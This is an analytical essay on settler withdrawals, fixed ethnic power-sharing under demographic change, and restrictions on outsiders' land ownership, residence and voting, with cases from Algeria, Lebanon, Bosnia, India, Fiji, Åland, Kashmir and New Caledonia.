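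The settlers expected de Gaulle to keep Algeria French. Instead he moved towards self-determination, which about three-quarters of voters approved in January 1961. That April, four retired generals took control of Algiers, but most conscripts refused to follow them and the revolt collapsed within days. Settlers and officers in the Secret Army Organization (OAS) then carried out bombings and murders that killed about 2,000 people, most of them Muslims. In March 1962, after France agreed a ceasefire with the Algerian nationalists, French soldiers fired on settler demonstrators in Algiers and killed dozens. Algeria became independent in July, and most settlers left that year.

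Algeria's settlers could bring down a government in Paris, but they couldn't hold Algeria against about nine million Muslims without the French army. They could also leave for France, which had to admit them as citizens, though it was an unfamiliar country to many of them, whose families came from Spain or Italy. Spectre suggests that having somewhere to go affects how settler rule ends, since white South Africans had no European state ready to take them in.

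Ian Lustick's *Unsettled States, Disputed Lands* (1993) compares Britain in Ireland, France in Algeria and Israel in the West Bank and Gaza to explain why some withdrawals endanger the state itself. When a state's ties to a territory are fairly weak, a government that gives it up risks only losing office. Once those ties pass what Lustick calls the regime threshold, the government also risks a coup or civil war. Past a further threshold, people see the territory as so naturally part of the country that no serious politician proposes leaving. France had passed the regime threshold by 1958. Lustick argues that de Gaulle could leave Algeria partly because he had first given France a new constitution with a stronger presidency.

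### Georgia and the Cherokee

The United States made two promises about Cherokee land that were hard to reconcile. In a 1791 treaty, it guaranteed the Cherokee the land they had not given up. In 1802, it promised Georgia that it would obtain the Indian land within the state's borders as soon as it could peaceably and on reasonable terms.

By the 1820s most Cherokee families farmed, and a wealthy minority owned plantations worked by enslaved people. The nation had written laws, courts and a script that a Cherokee named Sequoyah had invented for its language. In 1827 it adopted a constitution modelled partly on that of the United States. For decades American officials had urged the Cherokee to live this way, but Georgia's politicians saw these changes as a reason to act quickly, because people with farms and a constitution clearly meant to stay.

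Georgia extended its laws over the Cherokee territory and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in court. Thousands of miners arrived after prospectors found gold. In 1832 the state gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery while Cherokees still lived on it. Congress had passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. The act let the president negotiate the exchange of eastern tribal land for land west of the Mississippi.

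Samuel Worcester, a missionary, went to prison for living among the Cherokee without a licence from Georgia. In March 1832, Chief Justice Marshall ruled in Worcester v. Georgia that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia kept Worcester in prison anyway. The court had no practical way to compel the state before the court's next term, and President Andrew Jackson, who supported removal, did nothing to help. Worcester accepted a pardon in January 1833, which ended the dispute over his imprisonment but did not remove the settlers.

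In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. The elected government under John Ross had not authorized it, and most Cherokees opposed it. The Senate ratified it by one vote more than the required two-thirds. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen enforced the treaty with direct violence, driving families from their homes at gunpoint and holding them in crowded camps. About 16,000 people went west, and by common estimates some 4,000 died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

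Federal officials had lost control of settlers in the Ohio Valley, but under Jackson they wanted much the same result as Georgia did. Settlers and their neighbours, unlike the Cherokee, could vote for state legislators, congressmen and a president who would take their side. Settlers who help choose the government may have no need to rebel against it.

### Settlers who stay dependent

Most of these settlers were unusually well organized. *Settlers in Contested Lands*, edited by Haklai and Loizides, collects studies of less familiar cases. Based on Lustick's work, the editors initially expected that organized settlers, clumsy government policy and a hostile reaction from the residents would lead to oppression, violence and an unstable central state. The book concludes that this pattern fits Ireland, Algeria and Israel much better than most other places.

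In Libya in the 1930s, Mussolini's government planned, organized and paid for Italian settlement, so the settlers had little chance to set policy. Indonesia used its settlers in East Timor to help subdue local resistance and deflect foreign criticism. Turkish settlers in Cyprus have mostly stayed out of nationalist politics, and many share the worries of other migrants. Moroccans may outnumber the indigenous Sahrawis in Western Sahara by three to one, but researchers know very little about their political views. Israeli settlers have influenced government policy more than settlers in most of the other cases.

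Even organized movements of settlers don't always lead to conflict. Haklai and Loizides, in *Settlers and Conflict over Contested Territories*, cite research showing that international migrants almost never fight civil wars, even when they are in danger. The editors use "settlers" only for people whom a sponsor moves into a disputed area to change who rules it. Texas fits this definition awkwardly because Mexico brought in foreigners to secure its own rule there, which they later ended.

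### Why Israel could withdraw settlers from Sinai and Gaza

Israel has twice removed its own settlers against their will. The first removal followed its 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, which required it to leave the Sinai by April 1982. Parliament approved the treaty by 95 votes to 18, and most of the few thousand settlers accepted compensation and went. Others, joined by activists from elsewhere, barricaded themselves on rooftops in the town of Yamit. Soldiers carried them away and demolished the town. Ariel Sharon, who oversaw the evacuation as defence minister, had been one of the main promoters of settlement.

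In 2005 Sharon, by then prime minister, also removed about 8,000 settlers from Gaza. Members of his own party had rejected the plan in a ballot the year before, so he relied on opposition votes to pass it in parliament. Soldiers and police cleared the settlements in about a week. Israel kept control of Gaza's airspace, its coast and most of its land borders, and Spectre describes the change as swapping colonization for a siege.

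In both places the settlers couldn't have stayed without the army's protection. They were also few. Gaza's settlers were about one Israeli in 850, whereas the Europeans in Algeria had been about one French citizen in 50, not counting Algeria's Muslims. The settlers could move a short distance and remain in their own country, and the state helped pay for a new home. Sharon's reputation as a champion of settlement made it harder for opponents to call him weak.

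All of this depended on the soldiers obeying their orders. Some rabbis urged them to refuse in 2005, but very few did. Removing settlers from the West Bank would test soldiers' obedience much more, because about one Israeli in twenty now lives there, not counting East Jerusalem, and many settlers serve in the army that would have to evict them.

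## Do fixed shares of power for each group survive population change?

Milica Bookman hoped that groups would stop competing to outnumber each other if constitutions cut the link between a group's size and its power. The usual method is group power-sharing, in which a constitution gives each ethnic or religious group a fixed share of offices whatever its share of the population. Fiji's reserved seats of 1970 were a partial example. A group with a guaranteed share has less to fear from its neighbours' birth rate or from new arrivals, but the population keeps changing after politicians agree on the shares.

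### Lijphart's theory

Majority rule works badly where people vote by ethnic group. Elections hardly change who wins, so an ethnic party with a majority can dominate minorities "seemingly in perpetuity" (Horowitz, 2014).

The best-known alternative comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, whose *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (1998) describes four features. All the important groups join the government, and each runs its own affairs as far as possible. Seats and public jobs go to groups in proportion to their size, and a minority can veto decisions that are vital to it. Lijphart observes that leaders in the Netherlands (1917), Lebanon (1943), Colombia (1958) and Cyprus (1960) arrived at this pattern without copying one another, and concludes that it was the most rational choice for people facing civil strife.

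The choice was not always theirs, however. Greece, Turkey and Britain negotiated most of the Cypriot arrangement, and the Greek Cypriot leader, Archbishop Makarios, accepted it reluctantly. *Power sharing*, by Wolff and Cordell, lists Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium as cases with long periods of stability, and Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia as cases without them. The four stable countries are all prosperous and European, so their institutions may not be the only reason for their stability.

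Proportional shares of power can change with the vote instead of being fixed. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary call an arrangement "corporate" if the law names the groups and reserves places for them. In a "liberal" one, any party that wins enough votes gets a share of power, so voters decide which groups are included. Suppose a minority's party wins 40 per cent of the vote and receives four of ten ministries. If its vote later falls to 30 per cent, a liberal rule gives it three, while a corporate rule still gives it four until someone amends the constitution.

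### Who counted as Lebanese

The Ottoman province of Mount Lebanon was at least two-thirds Christian. In 1920 the French general Henri Gouraud added mostly Muslim towns and farmland to it, which left the new state about half Christian and half Muslim. Jaulin (2009), in *Démographie et politique au Liban sous le Mandat*, shows that the balance then depended on emigrants. About a quarter of Mount Lebanon's population had left, mainly for the Americas, as its silk industry declined, and most of those who left were Christian.

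The 1921 census recorded 555,454 residents and 130,784 emigrants. As a compromise, officials included only the emigrants who paid taxes, about 40 per cent of them, when they calculated each community's share. This raised the Christian share from 50.8 to 53.4 per cent. Including all the emigrants would have raised it to about 57 per cent, if the rest had the same religious mix as the taxpayers.

A few years later the French high commissioner, Henry de Jouvenel, proposed to create a large Christian majority by detaching the port of Tripoli and the Bekaa valley from Lebanon. Leading Christians refused because they feared for the country's economic independence and food supply. The 1926 constitution therefore shared offices among the religious communities, an arrangement Jouvenel regarded as temporary.

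Muslim politicians asked for another census because they hoped it would give them a larger share. During the 1932 count, some Muslim leaders urged Shia and Druze to register as Sunnis, while others asked officials to record them as Syrians. The Maronite patriarch, head of the largest Christian church, complained that officials had registered Iraqis, Syrians and Palestinians as Lebanese. Muslim leaders made the same complaint about Armenian refugees.

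The Monthly's *The Lebanese and Their Sects* gives 1,046,146 registered Lebanese, 793,396 of them living in the country. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) uses a total of 875,252, 58.7 per cent of them Christian. The totals probably differ because they include different numbers of emigrants.

### From six-to-five to parity

When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its Christian and Muslim leaders made an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. The president would be a Maronite, the prime minister a Sunni and the speaker of parliament a Shia. Christians would have six seats for every five held by Muslims, so from 1960 the 99-member parliament had 54 Christians and 45 Muslims.

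The political scientist Rania Maktabi argues that Muslims were the majority from the start and that Christian dominance never had a demographic basis (reported in Barshad 2019, *The World's Most Dangerous Census*). The 1921 figures for residents do not support this claim, but many Muslims boycotted that count. By the 1970s hardly anyone doubted that Muslims outnumbered Christians.

The civil war that began in 1975 lasted 15 years and killed perhaps 150,000 people. The outdated shares were one grievance among several. Palestinian armed groups had made Lebanon their main base, and Syria and Israel both sent in troops. Lijphart, quoted in *A reply to the critics*, argued that power-sharing had worked "quite well" from 1943 to 1975. That is fair for most of the period, although a shorter civil conflict in 1958 brought in American marines.

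The Taif Agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in Lebanon's parliament by enlarging it to 108 members. Muslims gained nine seats and Christians lost none. A later law raised the total to 128. The agreement also moved power from the Maronite president to the cabinet and its Sunni prime minister. It called for Lebanon to abolish sectarian shares in stages, which it has not done.

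Reserving half the seats in Lebanon's parliament for Christians did not give them an equal share of power. Voters of all sects in a district vote for all its seats, including those reserved for another sect. Jaulin cites the political scientist Elizabeth Picard, who found that the district boundaries of 1992 and 1996 let Muslim voters choose most of the Christian members. Christian parties therefore could not count on those members to block a decision.

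### Why Lebanon stopped counting

Lebanon has held no official census since 1932. Country Studies, a reference series, explains that Christians, especially Maronites, feared that proof of a Muslim majority would cost them their privileges. When a constitution sets shares of power by population, a group that expects a census to lower its share has a reason to prevent one.

People have a fairly good idea of the result anyway. In 2016 the interior ministry put voter lists online, apparently by accident. Barshad reports that the listed voters were 29 per cent Shia, 28 per cent Sunni and 21 per cent Maronite. Annahar cites a research firm's estimate that the Christian population had grown by 174.5 per cent since 1932 and the Muslim population by 785.1 per cent. Those rates put Christians at about 31 per cent today when applied to the 1932 figures Annahar uses.

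One way to measure the gap is to compare seats per head. If Christians are 31 per cent of the population and hold half the seats, they have 2.2 times as many seats per head as Muslims (50/31 divided by 50/69). Picard's estimate from the 1990s put Christians at 40 per cent, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A group has more to lose from a census when its share of seats is further above its share of the population.

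The old census still affects daily life. Maktabi told Barshad that applicants for citizenship must prove their family appears in it, and that people must vote where it registered their family, which may be hours from home. The political movement MMFIDAWLA, in *Census of Residents*, complains that the state did not know how many people needed Covid vaccines. The fixed shares also harm newcomers. Most Palestinian refugees in Lebanon are Sunni, and fear of upsetting the sectarian balance is a main reason the state has refused to naturalize them.

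Maktabi thinks the danger is exaggerated and that a census "will not make a revolution". The head of a Beirut statistics company told Barshad that he had a complete count but would not share it. He defended the current shares of power as a compromise that keeps Christians in authority and so prevents war.

### Cyprus broke down in three years

In 1960, Greek Cypriots and small Christian minorities made up about 82 per cent of Cyprus's population, and Turkish Cypriots about 18 per cent. The constitution gave Turkish Cypriots 30 per cent of ministers, members of parliament and civil servants, nearly twice as many posts per head as the rest of the population. Their vice-president could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities among each community's members of parliament. Armenians, Maronites and Roman Catholics had to join one of the two communities.

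Many Greek Cypriots thought the 70 to 30 division unfair from the start. Turkish Cypriots complained that the government was slow to give them the promised jobs, and in 1961 their members of parliament blocked the renewal of tax laws. In November 1963 Makarios proposed 13 amendments, which would have removed the vetoes and matched each group's share of public jobs to its share of the population. Turkey rejected them, and fighting began in December. Turkish Cypriots lost their places in government. They say they were driven out, while Greek Cypriots say the Turkish Cypriots walked out.

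The population of Cyprus had hardly changed in three years, so population change cannot explain the collapse of power-sharing. The majority had never accepted the shares, and many on both sides did not want a common state. The Republic of Cyprus still reserves 30 per cent of its parliamentary seats for Turkish Cypriots, but those seats have been empty since the breakdown.

### Bosnia and the people outside the three groups

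The constitution that ended Bosnia's war in 1995 names Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats as its constituent peoples. Each group holds one of the three seats in the presidency and five of the 15 in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber. In the 2013 census Bosniaks were about 50 per cent of the population, Serbs 31 and Croats 15, so Croats had more than three times as many of these seats per head as Bosniaks. The authorities of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of the country, rejected the census because they thought it included people who lived abroad.

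Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either body. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour, as Strasbourg Observers (2025) recounts. Later rulings extended the principle to a woman who declined to name an ethnic group, a Bosniak in Republika Srpska and a Serb in the Federation, the other half of the country. When the court returned to the subject in 2025, Bosnia had still not changed the rules.

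That case was brought by a voter, Slaven Kovačević, who could not vote for the Serb member of the presidency because he lived in the Federation. Six of the seven judges who first heard his case found discrimination in 2023, but in June 2025 the court's Grand Chamber declared his complaint inadmissible. According to the registry's summary of the European Court of Human Rights' *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), he needed to show a sufficiently direct link between the rules and harm to himself, and complaints that seek general constitutional change are an abstract critique of the law.

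The legal scholar Joseph Marko warned in Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025) that the decision could undo the court's earlier judgments against ethnic quotas. A reply on the same site, *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025), argues that his analysis neglects the court's reasons for finding the case inadmissible. The reply is more persuasive on the law, since the court did not declare the quotas lawful. But Bosnia's government is now under less pressure to change them.

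In Bosnia, as in Lebanon, a group may not get to choose who fills the post reserved for it. Bosniaks and Croats in the Federation can vote for either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the presidency. Željko Komšić has repeatedly won the Croat seat largely with Bosniak votes, which has angered the main Croat parties.

### Northern Ireland's cross-community votes

Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement reserves no seats for Catholics or Protestants. Parties receive most ministries according to the seats they win, so the Catholic population's slow growth could change the makeup of the government without a new agreement. In 2022 Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland, became the largest party, and in 2024 Michelle O'Neill became the first nationalist first minister.

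The agreement does name groups for some votes. Each member of the assembly registers as unionist, nationalist or other, and important decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. One way to pass such a measure is to win 60 per cent of all votes, including at least 40 per cent of each of the two groups. The assembly elected in 2022 had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If all the nationalists, all the others and 14 unionists voted for a measure, it would have 67 of 90 votes and still fail, because 14 is just under 38 per cent of the unionists. It would need a fifteenth unionist vote to pass, even if there were more "others" to vote for it.

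This protects unionists now that they are no longer a majority, but disadvantages voters who reject both labels. The rules also make it easy to stop the government, because the first minister and deputy first minister hold office jointly, and if one resigns, the other loses office too. Sinn Féin brought the government down this way in 2017, and it took three years to restore. The Democratic Unionist Party did the same in 2022, and it took two years to restore.

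Basing power-sharing on votes does not always keep it flexible. Clingendael's *Lebanon’s rigid consociationalism* contrasts Lebanon, where the groups that share power are set in advance, with Iraq, whose 2005 constitution bases power-sharing on how people vote. Yet by custom, Iraqi parties have made the president a Kurd, the prime minister a Shia and the speaker a Sunni. The paper *Iraq’s Constitution of 2005* attributes part of the country's turmoil to the lack of lasting guarantees of shared power at the national level.

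### India's frozen seats

India has no ethnic quotas for the main communities in parliament, but its states have had fixed shares of seats for fifty years. The constitution originally required parliament to reallocate seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, after every census. In the 1970s the government was pressing states to promote family planning, and its health minister acknowledged that states that slowed their population growth were losing representation. In 1976 parliament froze each state's share based on the 1971 census. Hindustan Times' *The population politics behind the 1976 freeze* adds that a later amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026.

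Birth rates fell sooner in India's south than in most of the Hindi-speaking north. According to Hindustan Times' *What will 2051 look like in terms of population?*, the Hindi belt had 1.64 times the south's population in 1971 and 2.17 times in 2011, and official projections put it at 2.63 times by 2036. The Hindi belt has about 1.7 times as many seats as the south, so a southerner had about 1.27 times as much representation as someone in the Hindi belt in 2011, and would have about 1.5 times as much by 2036.

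In April 2026 the government proposed a larger Lok Sabha. Ministers promised every state an equal increase, but the bills did not guarantee it, and southern leaders said their states would lose influence because they had controlled population growth. The constitutional amendment failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority.

The lower house approved a new version of the bill by 363 votes to 166, and the upper house passed it on 3 December 2026 by 177 to 65. Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) reports that the bill increases every state's seats by half and keeps the 1971 shares until 2051. The DMK, a Tamil party that had led the opposition in the south, supported the bill after obtaining written guarantees of Tamil Nadu's 7.18 per cent share. Hindustan Times' *New quota bill proposes 50 per cent increase in seats* (2026) explains that officials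 will redraw constituencies within each state using a recent census.

Southern states have a reasonable complaint, since they lowered their birth rates as the national government asked. But the freeze also gives less representation to a young voter in Bihar, who had no part in that state's birth rate. The freeze excludes nobody by ethnicity, and a Bihari who moves to Chennai and registers there gets the same vote as a Tamil. By 2051 the shares will be 80 years out of date, and the south will probably have more to lose from a recount than it does now.

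### Fixed offices or a veto

The size of the gap between a group's share of power and its share of the population does not determine whether an arrangement lasts. Since 1970 Belgium has divided its cabinet equally between Dutch and French speakers, although Dutch speakers are about 60 per cent of the population, so French speakers have 1.5 times as many ministers per head. Belgium had already stopped asking about language in its census in 1961, because the results decided which language local officials used and so could move the language border. The arrangement has produced long deadlocks but no war. Dutch speakers may tolerate it partly because they run their own regional government.

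Fixed shares of power increasingly favor a group as its share of the population falls, so it has more reason to resist changing them, while the growing group has more to gain from forcing a change. The groups would find it easier to agree on how to revise the shares at the start, before they know which of them will grow. But shares that follow each new census would do little to reassure a group that already expects to shrink.

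A veto limited to vital matters can protect a group whose share of the population is falling, without guaranteeing it the same number of offices. Unionists in Northern Ireland lost the post of first minister when their vote fell, but they can still block the decisions they fear most. The other side may accept such a veto more readily than a permanent surplus of seats for the minority, provided the minority does not use it on everything. In Cyprus, Makarios wanted to abolish the vetoes as well as the 70 to 30 division, because he thought they prevented the majority from governing.

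## Do limits on outsiders' land purchase, residence and voting protect a community?

Power-sharing agreements divide offices between groups but leave people free to move in. Some communities have instead passed laws restricting which newcomers can own land, settle with the full rights of a local, or vote. A law that restricts only one of these leaves the others open, so a people can keep all its land and still become a minority on it.

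### Land that nobody can sell in Fiji

Soon after Britain took over Fiji in 1874, its governor, Sir Arthur Gordon, stopped most sales of indigenous land. Congress did the opposite a decade later when it imposed allotment on American reservations. Indigenous Fijians still own nearly nine-tenths of their country, mostly through clans called mataqali, while Māori, who could sell their land, lost most of it. Fiji's 2013 constitution bars indigenous Fijians from permanently transferring this land to anyone except the state, which has to return it once it no longer serves a public purpose.

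Outsiders can lease the land. Since 1940 a central board has arranged the leases and collected the rent. For decades it could keep up to a quarter for its costs, and chiefs at three levels took 30 per cent of the rest. Out of $1,000 in rent, the board could take $250 and the chiefs $225, leaving $525 for everyone else, or $5.25 each in a clan with 100 ordinary members. The military-backed government ended the chiefs' larger shares in 2011 and ordered equal payments to all members.

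The ban on sales also makes it hard for owners to borrow, since a bank cannot seize and sell their land if they fail to repay. Tenants can borrow against a lease, but the lease loses value as it runs out. Suppose a 30-year lease earns a farmer $1,000 a year after rent. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the lease is worth about $15,400 at the start but only $4,300 when five years remain. By then the farmer can borrow little and has hardly any reason to plant or build.

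Many of the 30-year farm leases that Indo-Fijians held under a 1976 law began to expire in 1997. Some landowning clans wanted the land for themselves, and others resented the rents, which the law had kept low. Thousands of families had to leave farms where they had often lived for generations. Indigenous Fijians kept their land even when Indo-Fijians outnumbered them, but the tenants who had made much of it productive had no lasting claim to it.

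### Ancestry and land in the Northern Marianas

The Northern Mariana Islands, north of Guam, joined the United States under a covenant that their voters approved in 1975. Article XII of the islands' constitution lets only people of Northern Marianas descent own land permanently. Others can lease it for up to 55 years; the limit was originally 40. Descent at first required at least one-quarter ancestry from the two indigenous peoples, the Chamorro and the Carolinians. In 2014 voters reduced this to any degree of ancestry.

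American courts would normally strike down a land law that classified buyers by ancestry. In Wabol v. Villacrusis (1990), a federal appeals court considered a lease on Saipan, the main island, that could have run for 50 years. The tenants argued that Article XII denied them equal protection of the law. The judges wrote that the Bill of Rights was not meant to be "a genocide pact for diverse native cultures". They held that the right to equal protection did not automatically apply in full to land ownership in such a territory, where land was scarce and central to the islanders' culture.

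Article XII did not keep the islanders in the majority. Garment factories and hotels brought in workers from China and the Philippines, and by the 2000 census Chamorros and Carolinians were about a quarter of the population. Most of the workers were not American citizens and could not vote, so the islanders still controlled the government. The law also made land ownership uncertain. When a tourist boom raised prices in the late 1980s, former owners sued to undo deals in which outsiders had paid for land through local buyers.

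In 2016 the same appeals court refused to let the islanders restrict the vote by ancestry, even in referendums on Article XII. Any American citizen who settles there and registers can therefore vote on whether to keep the land rule.

### Åland's right of domicile

Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands with about 30,000 people, belongs to Finland. After Finnish independence in 1917, most islanders wanted to join Sweden. The League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland in 1921, on condition that Finland protect the islanders' language, land and local government.

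Åland's main protection since 1951 has been the right of domicile, a kind of regional citizenship. People need it to vote for Åland's parliament, and they generally need either it or a special permit to own land or run a business. A child living in Åland inherits it from a parent. Other Finnish citizens can apply after living there for five years if they know enough Swedish. People who move away for more than five years lose it.

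Swedish speakers remain a large majority in Åland, which still has its own parliament. The limits do modest harm because newcomers can gain the same rights as locals. But foreigners must first become Finnish citizens, and a family that has lived on the islands for several years may have no vote on regional laws. The limit on buyers probably also lowers the price islanders can get for seaside houses.

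### Jammu and Kashmir after Article 35A

Jammu and Kashmir, India's only Muslim-majority state, had rules against outsiders buying land before it joined India. Its Hindu ruler adopted them in 1927, partly because local Hindus feared competition from Punjabis. In 1954, a presidential order added Article 35A to India's constitution. The article let the state's legislature define "permanent residents" and reserve land, government jobs and the right to settle in the state for them.

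These rules kept most land with local families and probably helped preserve the Muslim majority. They also excluded people who had lived there for generations. Hindu and Sikh refugees who arrived from Pakistan in 1947 could vote in national elections, but they and their descendants could not vote for the state assembly. The state recruited sanitation workers from Punjab in 1957 and let them settle there, but their children could get state jobs only as sweepers. Until a court ruling in 2002, women who married outsiders lost their status, and afterwards they still could not pass it on to their children.

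In August 2019 Narendra Modi's government ended the state's autonomy and Article 35A. It detained thousands of people, cut off telephones and the internet, and divided the state into two territories under closer central control. It said the special status had encouraged separatism, deterred investment and denied equal rights to women and refugees. Many Kashmiris feared the government wanted to end the Muslim majority, and Pakistan, which also claims Kashmir, accused it of this.

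Under rules issued in 2020, an Indian can become a local "domicile" after living in the territory for 15 years, or after studying there for seven years and sitting certain exams. Any Indian can now buy non-agricultural land, and officials can make exceptions for farmland. The immediate effect was small. The Indian government told parliament that 185 outsiders had bought land between 2020 and 2022. In 2025 the territory's government reported about 83,000 domicile certificates for people who had not been permanent residents, in a population of more than 12 million. Some of them may have been refugees and workers who had long been excluded.

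Ladakh, the mostly Buddhist and Muslim region that became the other territory, has fewer than 300,000 people and no legislature. Many in its Buddhist district, Leh, welcomed the separation in 2019 but soon realized that they had also lost the protection of Article 35A. Buddhist and Muslim leaders now jointly demand statehood and a constitutional status that would give tribal councils power over land. In 2025 the government reserved 85 per cent of public jobs for locals. It counts the 15 years' residence needed to qualify as a local only from October 2019, so no newcomer can qualify before 2034. It did not restrict land purchases. In September 2025, police shot dead four people during a protest in Leh, where a crowd had set fire to the office of Modi's party. Talks resumed the next month.

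### New Caledonia's frozen roll

New Caledonia, a French archipelago east of Australia, relies mainly on voting limits. Any French citizen can move there. The indigenous Kanak are about two-fifths of the population and provide most of the support for independence. They have reason to be wary of newcomers, because in 1972 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer explicitly recommended in a circular settlement from outside to counter demands for independence, as Tahiti Infos' *Nouvelle-Calédonie : attirer de nouveaux habitants, enjeu économique et politique* (2026) recounts.

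After a decade of violence, the two sides and the French government made peace in 1988. Ten years later they signed the Nouméa Accord, which promised a gradual transfer of powers, votes on independence and a restricted electorate for the three provincial assemblies and the Congress, the territory's parliament. Gosselin (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a report to France's National Assembly, explains that newcomers could at first qualify after ten years' residence, but that France amended its constitution in 2007 to freeze the roll. It then included only people who had settled before November 1998 and, under certain conditions, their descendants, so newcomers who came later could not qualify however long they stayed.

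The roll excluded 7.9 per cent of registered voters in 1998 and 17.1 per cent, or 37,492 people, in early 2026. Over 10,000 of those 37,492 were born in New Caledonia. Everyone excluded could still vote in French national and municipal elections.

Bruno Py, a law lecturer who had moved to Nouméa, the capital, in 1995, challenged the original ten-year rule. In *Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the rule had the legitimate aim of stopping recent arrivals with weak ties from deciding the outcome. But the judges thought ten years might be disproportionate. Py had to obey laws made by Congress, some of which could carry prison sentences, and ten years covered two of Congress's terms. They still ruled against him because European human rights law allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. New Caledonia was in a temporary process of self-determination,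 and the rule had helped to end a bloody conflict.

The decision gives limited support to the present roll, because residents could meet the ten-year rule by waiting, whereas the frozen roll excludes people who arrived after 1998 however long they stay. A transition also becomes a weaker justification the longer it lasts. In September 2025 France's Constitutional Council upheld the freeze because it is part of the constitution, but acknowledged that the growing number of excluded people could justify a review. RNZ's *French Constitutional Council upholds 'frozen' electoral list in New Caledonia* (2025) reports that the residents who brought that case planned to go to the European court.

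### The attempt to widen the roll

Voters rejected independence in referendums in 2018, 2020 and 2021, though most independence supporters boycotted the last one. Loyalists, who want the territory to remain French, argued that the transition was over. In 2024 the French government proposed to add anyone with ten years' residence to the electoral roll, without the consent of the main independence parties. Riots broke out around Nouméa in May as the National Assembly debated the bill, and the government later abandoned it. Decloitre (2026), in *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll*, puts the toll of the riots at 14 deaths, more than 2 billion euros of damage and a fall of about 13.5 per cent in economic output.

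In July 2025 negotiators at Bougival, near Paris, signed a draft that would have created a State of New Caledonia within the French Republic, with its own nationality. France would have kept control of defence, currency, policing and courts, at least at first. The FLNKS, the main independence coalition, soon disowned its negotiators' signatures because the text did not lead to full sovereignty. The other main parties signed a revised version in January 2026. According to Devpolicy Blog's *After Bougival* (2026), the National Assembly rejected the constitutional bill on 2 April by 190 votes to 107, with the left and the far right opposed.

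In May the French parliament instead admitted only the 10,569 excluded voters born in New Caledonia, of whom 4,145 were Kanak under customary law. Neither main camp liked this compromise. The FLNKS wanted a full political agreement first, and Loyalists objected that parliament had left out about 1,700 spouses and civil partners of qualified voters. About 27,000 people, 12 per cent of the general roll, remain excluded.

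The new voters voted in the provincial elections on 28 June. In the Southern Province, which has about three-quarters of the population, the anti-independence list won 28 of 40 seats, eight more than in 2019, according to Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026). The new voters made up only 7 per cent of the roll there, so they probably do not explain most of the gain.

But a longer roll also raises the number of votes a small party needs, because a list wins seats only if it gets votes equal to at least 5 per cent of the number of registered voters. DNC's *Les effets politiques de l’intégration des natifs* (2026) calculates that this minimum rose in the South from 5,422 votes in 2019 to just over 6,340. About half of the rise came from the newly admitted voters. A moderate independence alliance missed the threshold and lost all its seats in the province.

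Loyalists then reached a deal with a smaller party, Éveil océanien, to form a majority in Congress, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Comment l’Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un accord* (2026). Independence supporters still lead the other two provinces, which have a quarter of the population but 22 of the 54 seats in Congress. The restricted roll helped the Kanak share power, but it could not make independence supporters a majority.

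By late November the Bougival plan had failed and talks had stopped until after the 2027 presidential election. The overseas minister still spoke of changing the territory's basic law before then, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026). The Southern Province was advertising for new residents in the Paris metro, and New Caledonia's government wanted to exempt wealthy retirees who moved there from tax on their pensions for 15 years. The population had fallen by about 7,000 since 2019, and the province's president, Sonia Backès, said that newcomers were essential to the territory's survival. In DNC's *La campagne d’attractivité de la province Sud fâche*, Emmanuel Tjibaou, an independence leader, asks whether anyone has learned from the past. Under the present rules the new retirees could not vote for the territory's Congress, but a later reform could give them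 the vote.

### Should birth decide who has rights?

Liberals object that nobody earns their ancestry. The political theorist Joseph Carens compared citizenship in rich countries to feudal privilege, since people inherit it and it greatly affects their chances in life. A law that reserves land for people with Chamorro ancestors seems open to the same criticism. Michael Walzer defended a community's right to choose whom it admits. But he argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that it must offer citizenship to those it has let in to live and work, because otherwise its citizens rule them as tyrants. His argument is a serious objection to New Caledonia's frozen roll and the old rules in Kashmir.

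Defenders reply that equal rules favour whoever is richer or more numerous. If 1 per cent of Finns bought a summer house in Åland, the buyers would number about 56,000, nearly twice the island population. If one Indian in 5,000 moved to Ladakh, there would be about as many newcomers as residents. Each buyer or migrant would only be exercising an ordinary right, but the residents could lose control of their home region, whereas a Finn who cannot buy in Åland can still buy elsewhere in Finland.

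In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka distinguishes protecting a minority from outsiders' decisions from restricting its own members' freedom. He defends the first and is wary of the second, but concedes that a ban on selling land both protects the group and restricts its members, who then have less to borrow against.

The reply justifies slowing outsiders down more easily than it justifies excluding them for good. Five years' residence and a language test show some commitment to Åland, and anyone who settles there can meet those requirements, but nobody can acquire a Chamorro grandparent. A permanent ban on buying land still does less harm than a permanent ban on voting, because a tenant who can vote can help change the laws, which a landowner without a vote cannot do.

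### Why some protections lasted

Fiji's land law has survived several coups and constitutions. Indigenous Fijians dominated the army, and their chiefs long had a veto, so no rival group could repeal it. Smaller communities have needed outside help or a veto of their own to keep such laws.

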